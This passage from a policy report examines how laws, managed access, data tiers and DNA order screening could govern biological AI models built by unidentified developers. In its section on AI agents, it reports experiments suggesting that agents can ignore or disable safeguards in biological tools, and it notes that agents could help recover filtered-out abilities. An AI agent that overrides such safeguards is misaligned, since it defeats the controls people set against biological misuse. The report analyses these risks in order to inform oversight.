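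State laws now impose the main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who trains one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone with biological weapons.

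New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

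California's definition does not exclude volunteers or people using pseudonyms, but the 100 rented processors that could reach the EU's threshold in a month would need about 80 years to reach California's. An informal group is even less likely to earn $500 million. The table compares the thresholds with some actual training runs. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on six operations per weight per token.

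| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 650-million-weight protein model | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| ESM3, smallest version, one pass through the data | about 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| EU line for modifiers who don't know the original figure | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | about 6 × 10²² |
| EU line for general-purpose models; US reporting line for biological models, 2023–2025 | 10²³ |
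| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, largest version | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California's frontier models | 10²⁶ |

Even the largest biological model in the table used only about 1/45 of California's training-compute threshold, and it probably wouldn't meet the law's general-use requirement either.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding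 federal safety standards. The proposals are aimed at frontier AI, so they would cover a small protein model only if Congress or the new regulator defined the term to include it. None of them clearly replaces the 2023 reporting threshold for biological models.

Criminal law does apply to everyone, without any threshold. It is a federal crime to knowingly develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction intending someone to use them for a violent crime. These offences depend on what the person knew or intended. A prosecutor could use them against someone who built a model to help a terrorist, if the police could find that person, but not against an enthusiast who uploaded something dangerous without thinking.

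### China

China has no comprehensive AI law, but several of its rules affect who may build and share models. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research institutions that don't offer one. The Cybersecurity Law requires websites to check users' real identities before letting them publish. Users can still appear under a nickname, so an uploader to a Chinese site may be pseudonymous to other users but not to the site. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 allows only legally established organisations to carry out high-risk and medium-risk biotechnology research, with official approval or registration, so an informal group couldn't qualify. It is unclear whether training a protein model counts as such research, and the identity checks on Chinese sites don't cover Chinese developers who upload to Hugging Face.

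### What EU law requires of hosting sites

If the uploader can't be found, an overseer may turn to the site. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to any site that stores material for users in the EU, even if the site is American. A site isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, and EU law doesn't let governments require it to monitor everything its users upload. Once it knows, it has to act quickly or risk liability. It must also give people an easy way to report illegal material, explain its decision to an uploader whose material it removes, and tell the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life.

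A notice should contain the exact address of the page, a statement that the sender believes the complaint to be accurate, and normally the sender's name and email address. It should also explain why the material is illegal under EU law or the law of a member state. This would be difficult for a biological model, since the AI Act doesn't prohibit publishing a model merely because it could help someone design a pathogen, and so even proof that the model is dangerous might not show that it is illegal.

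Under the Digital Services Act, a notice gives the site knowledge of illegal content only if a careful operator could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Evidence that the uploader had offered the model to terrorists might be enough, as might proof that the weights were stolen. Google DeepMind could probably get a leaked copy of AlphaFold 3 removed more easily than a biosecurity expert could get a hazardous model removed. The site could still remove the hazardous model under its own rules, but the Act wouldn't oblige it to.

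The 2026 amendment to the AI Act shows how a specific ban changes this. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited supplying AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, if the supplier hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It applies regardless of computing power. Someone who reports one of the image tools that AI Forensics tested can now cite this ban and attach a test result.

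Legislators could write a similar ban for a biological ability, but a site usually could not safely test whether a model had it.

The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services pose to public health and security. Hugging Face has fewer registered users than that worldwide, at 18 million, but the law also counts visitors without accounts. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects sites from most civil claims over what users post, but it is unclear how the courts would apply it to model weights.

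### Whether the laws should reach further

Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that models trained on biological data are more dangerous than the kind the EU has regulated, because they could make an attack far worse. Hopkins wants general guidance that covers the most powerful biological models, because case-by-case decisions would be uneven and would miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office.

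Qureshi and colleagues would begin with a decision on ESM3, followed by new guidelines that recognise generality within a field such as protein biology. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a biological model as a systemic risk without first calling it general-purpose. Amending the Act would be slow, but it would remove the argument about language. They also suggest export controls on biological models, but these would do little about open models because EU export rules generally exempt software that is already public.

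Part of their case depends on a judgement that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that they didn't test it. ESM3 is also an awkward example, because viral proteins had already been left out of its training data. It also has a known developer, EvolutionaryScale. Each of their proposals would give the Commission more power over companies like this, but none would help it identify an uploader.

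One reason not to regulate small developers is that rules could hinder research. The European Commission justifies the open-source exemption by saying that open models contribute to research and innovation, and it wants a test simple enough for the many people who have to apply it. This matters in biology, where a graduate student who fine-tunes a protein model to study wheat gains nothing from compliance paperwork and may decide not to publish the model if it is required.

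Duties on volunteers are also hard to enforce. A scientist who uploads under her own name would probably comply, but a pseudonymous user with bad intentions would not, so most of the burden would fall on the people who cause the least concern. Regulators would also have to read the paperwork for a large number of models, since Epoch AI's database alone contains hundreds of fine-tuned ones.

Hopkins answers that only the most powerful models would face strict rules and that the research exemption would protect academic work. But the exemption weakens the proposal because universities build most of the documented biological models. A generous exemption could exempt most developers, including some that Hopkins wants to cover, while a narrow one would bring back the objection about open science. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations on advanced open-weight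 models in general, recommends allowing more openness where developers have shown that a release is safe. Arc could try to show this for Evo 2, since it has safety advisers and test results, but a lone developer may have neither.

Lowering the computing threshold would make this problem worse. Regulators would need a threshold of around 10²¹ FLOP to catch the smallest ESM3, which would also catch many harmless models. They would need one below 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to catch the fine-tuned protein model in the worked example. A single high-end processor can do that much computation in 17 minutes, and an ordinary graphics card can do it in a few days, so the rule would also cover a good deal of student coursework. A duty that applied only to people who trained models on particular hazardous data could exempt the student with the wheat model, but the regulator would need some way to know who had the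 data.

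## Managed access, data levels and DNA order screening: controlling access instead of tracking builders

A law that covered every small biological model would also cover student coursework, so some biosecurity researchers instead want checks on people who ask for a finished model, ask for hazardous data to train one, or order DNA that a model has designed. None of these checks requires knowing who built the model.

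### Managed access to models

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a detailed plan for managed access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels, based mainly on how much a tool could help with misuse. Access conditions also depend on how people use the tool. They are less strict for people who use a model on the host's servers than for those who download it, because the host keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual requests.

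| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or DNA model whose output nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
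| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens and new experiments on them | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

To identify a user, software would confirm an email address or phone number, and somebody would check that the user belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. Users who must give a reason for access would also need stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or an official document, and evidence of a link to science, such as publications. For access tied to a specific project, the host would review a grant or similar documents and might contact a colleague of the user. Carter and Butchello modelled these steps on the way DNA companies check their customers. For their riskiest orders, those companies check further and often ask for a signature from the customer's biosafety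 officer.

The framework doesn't assign levels to particular models, but AlphaFold 3 looks much like the example for level 1, and Evo 2 like the one for level 2. If so, Google DeepMind restricts AlphaFold 3's weights more than the framework would call for, while Arc restricts Evo 2 less. But Evo 2's level might be lower because Arc left the most worrying viruses out of the training data, or higher because researchers have tested designs from adapted versions in the laboratory.

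A pseudonymous developer could build a model without any check, because the framework is voluntary and developers decide which level their tools belong to. To download a level 2 model and fine-tune it, however, the same person would have to give a name and an affiliation. The framework accepts membership of a "relevant group", so a volunteer in a community like OpenBioML might pass without a university address.

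Licences for level 2 models should allow sharing only with other identified, legitimate users, and licences for levels 3 and 4 should forbid sharing. If the volunteer posted a copy publicly anyway, anyone who downloaded that copy would avoid the check. For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello suggest systems that let approved users work with the weights but not export them.

### Who would run the checks and pay for them

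Developers could run the checks themselves. At level 2 this might take little more than a registration form, but somebody would still have to read the answers, and university laboratories often lose staff. Carter and Butchello think shared platforms would be more efficient and consistent. A research funder, a scientific collaboration or a journal could run one. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own tools.

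Staff at US national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to do the job, but scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by the US government. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed added that some researchers may not want to identify themselves, in case their interests make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

Platforms are also expensive to maintain, because the host pays for computing, software updates and user support for as long as people use the tools. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for new platforms where they are needed, and to give free or cheap computing to developers who follow the procedures. The computing would be a useful incentive for a university laboratory, and perhaps for an informal community that needs processors.

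Parts of this system already exist. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS share the data from one sensitive study through tiered access. Anthony Gitter, the Wisconsin researcher who described developers bypassing journals, compares several repositories in *Disseminating biological AI models* (2025). He calls Hugging Face's gated models and datasets "quite good", but says that Zenodo, a research archive that can restrict files, lacks features he wants. A Hugging Face gate could work for level 2 if the developer checked users' affiliations.

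### Biosecurity Data Levels

Builders need data even when nobody can identify them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most hazardous data in five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name follows laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
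| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a log of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | An accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

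At the two highest levels, the data would stay in a trusted research environment. A researcher sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with health records. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the environment. Scientists have done good research in existing systems of this kind, but these systems were not designed for large AI training runs.

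The first check would come before an experiment starts. The scientist in charge would use a simple tool from a new Pathogen Data Board to classify the data the experiment will produce, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create the Board, give scientists a right of appeal, and apply the rules to privately funded research too. If Congress is slow, funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health could start by applying the rules to their own grantees.

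A pseudonymous builder would face a check when they requested the data. From BDL-2 upwards they would have to prove their identity, and at BDL-3 and BDL-4 they would never receive a copy. Nobody would need to monitor what they did with other data.

### Whether data are the real bottleneck

The proposal relies on the claim that biological models are limited more by data than by computing. Anyone can rent processors, but measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory, trained staff and money. Epoch AI and scientists associated with Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develops protein-design software, also consider data the main limit. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) write that the supply of large, well-curated datasets is a limiting factor and that the amount of computing is a flawed guide to risk.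 They mention a model that takes minutes to train on an ordinary laptop and was among the best of its time at a virus-related task.

The rules Bloomfield and colleagues propose would cover only new data. Many viral sequences are already public, which is why Arc had to filter them out when it trained Evo 2, and no government could recall all the copies. This leaves a big gap at BDL-1, which consists mostly of sequences and structures, because a builder can already collect plenty of them without asking permission.

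The rule would have more effect at the higher levels, where each dataset takes costly experiments to produce. Its value would grow over time, provided that new datasets are much better than the ones already public and that dangerous models need them. Bloomfield and colleagues treat that need as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that some models already predict the properties of viruses from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences, which are plentiful.

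They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. This is sensible, because vaccine developers can't wait for a committee to approve access, but the data would then be public permanently.

The scheme could benefit open-source developers. If strangers can't get the data needed to make an open model dangerous, there is less reason to stop Arc or anyone else from publishing weights.

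### How DNA companies screen orders

A design stays in a computer until somebody makes the molecule, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. They also check the customer's identity and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the product. If the software flags an order, staff can question the customer, refuse the order or tell the authorities. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure.

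DNA order screening applies to the buyer at the time of purchase. It doesn't affect someone who builds a model under a pseudonym and never orders DNA. But it could stop a buyer who downloaded an open model years ago and has no connection with its builder. Managed access and data controls would no longer affect that buyer.

### The rules in late 2026

The White House issued a new national policy on DNA synthesis screening on 5 November 2026, replacing a weaker framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged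 orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that such software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so in December 2026 screening of DNA orders in the United States still depends largely on companies' own choices.

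The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, so a member of an informal community who buys DNA with their own money may not be screened unless the supplier screens everybody. Many suppliers probably will, since separating federally funded customers from the rest is inconvenient, but a company without federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other experts' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but isn't sure NIST will get the money for all its new work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. She adds that scientists can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, so screening can be only one defence among several.

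Congress could extend the screening duty to all suppliers, and NTI wants it to do so by combining two bipartisan bills. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is not legally binding. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a legal duty to screen.

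The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes DNA order screening, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). The Commission published the draft in December 2025, and politicians were still debating it in July, as The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* reported. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* found that screening practice in Europe was uneven, and it will probably remain so until the act passes.

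American rules may have some effect abroad in the meantime, since foreign companies could adopt them to keep their American customers, as Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funded Epoch AI's database and supported NTI's framework. Judging by their target, many suppliers probably don't yet do both.

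Screening software also works best on sequences that resemble known threats, and AI can design sequences that resemble them less. Google DeepMind has developed an experimental way to put a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins, which would help DNA companies recognise them (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). But a pseudonymous builder has no reason to add a mark, and Carter and Butchello warn that users can remove such features from a fully open model. The mark would therefore mostly identify designs from developers who are already careful.

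### AI agents and the skills a builder needs

The expertise needed to build a useful biological model has kept most outsiders from building one. AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task, write code and operate other software, make this barrier less reliable.

In December 2024, Curtis and colleagues saw little to worry about. When researchers asked GPT-4 to set up a protein-design task, it mostly repeated existing tutorials and made mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, cites newer tests in which agents could choose and run several biological tools. It warns that people without expertise may use agents to build or adapt such tools. The brief relies mainly on expert opinion and doesn't estimate how many more people could now build a model. Even a modest increase would matter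 to an overseer, because the newcomers are less likely than a university group to publish a paper or have a safety committee.

AI agents weaken managed access more than the other controls. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents will increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. The MIT students took about four months to match AlphaFold 3, and a team whose agents do much of the programming may need less time. Safeguards inside a tool may not help either, since experiments suggest that agents can ignore or disable them. Keeping a model on a server still helps somewhat, because the host can verify users and spot a program that sends thousands of requests. But a person the host turns away may be able to use an agent to adapt an open model instead.

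Data controls should hold up better, because an agent can clean a dataset and write the training code but can't look up measurements that nobody has published. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents could help users recover abilities that a developer filtered out, although for now this recovery requires suitable data. Data controls could lose some of their advantage if automated laboratories start running experiments for anyone who pays, and those laboratories would need to check their customers too.

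DNA order screening depends least on how much skill it takes to build a model, because a novice using an AI agent and an experienced virologist would face the same check when ordering DNA. The brief lists screening and data governance among the safeguards that become more important. AI companies have an interest in recommending measures that others would have to carry out, but the brief also recommends that these companies test their agents together with biological tools and monitor how the agents use those tools.

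### Who would be shut out

Gitter wants biological models to be open by default, but he supports controlled repositories for those that pose a specific, identified risk. He thinks researchers should anticipate when a model would be too dangerous to share even that way, and not build it. Other scientists worry more about who would lose access.

Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees feared that tests of legitimacy would favour established, wealthy institutions over newer ones and over scientists in poorer countries. One wanted a person, not software, to judge the answers. Carter and Butchello also argue that a hosted model can widen access. A student in Dhaka without an expensive processor could use a large model through a web page, and might find that far more useful than a model file she can't run.

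Hosted access helps people who want a model's predictions, but not those who want to build on it. Curtis and colleagues point to advances that outside researchers made by working with the internals of published models, which a hosted version would have hidden. Some hosts let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, but the hosts decide what kinds of changes are possible.

Many members of informal communities want to modify models, so they have more to lose from managed access than most users. A member could probably pass the checks for a level 2 model. At level 4, a lone developer may have no grant to show and no colleague for the host to call. That obstacle seems acceptable for a handful of very risky tools, and Carter and Butchello expect the higher levels to contain fewer tools than the lower ones. If cautious hosts began to ask the same questions about a model of wheat, the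 checks would do more harm than good.

### Whether scientists can trust the gatekeepers

Many protein scientists suspect that companies use safety as an excuse to limit access to protein-design tools. Curtis and colleagues surveyed the Rosetta Commons community and found that most respondents did not believe the safety reasons developers had given, but were more divided on whether such limits can ever be justified. Respondents volunteered for the survey, so they may not be typical of the field. Some members of the community also doubted DeepMind's stated reason for withholding the weights of AlphaMissense, the disease-gene model that Johnson had cited as a good example of caution. Gitter thinks that mixing biosecurity with commercial interests makes it harder to assess the real risks.

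A public risk scale would make it harder for companies to present commercial restrictions as biosecurity measures. If AlphaFold 3 belongs at level 1, for example, a company could still restrict a similar model for commercial reasons, but it couldn't plausibly cite biosecurity. However, developers rate their own tools under NTI's framework, so a company could exaggerate the danger of a product it wanted to keep to itself. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for data is better on this point, because their Board would be independent of the agencies that fund research, and scientists could appeal its decisions.

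The fear with DNA screening is that big suppliers will shape rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that a uniform standard would put suppliers on an equal footing, and that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. They cite a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Companies that already screen would certainly gain from a law requiring it, since they now compete with others that save money by not screening, so their commercial interest coincides with safety in this case.

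### The cost of keeping a gate open

An open model needs hardly any attention once it is online. Gitter points out that many forms of controlled access need much more, because somebody has to answer requests and keep the system running. Curtis and colleagues warn that a small academic group may be unable to do this, which could make its model unavailable to everyone. They want outside support for any access controls that academic models need.

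Suppose a doctoral student shares a model only with people whose requests they approve, then graduates and stops reading the requests. New users can no longer get the model, although they could still download it if it were open, and only people who asked in time have copies. A funder could prevent this by requiring a shared platform to take over the requests, but the funder would have to keep paying long after the original grant ended.

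Trusted research environments would cost even more, because they need secure computers powerful enough to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building them and suggest that user fees could help cover the running costs. Those fees would have to be low, or waived for some users, to avoid excluding the small laboratories the system is meant to help. DNA companies, by contrast, can recover the cost of screening from each sale, and they have staff to handle requests for as long as they stay in business.
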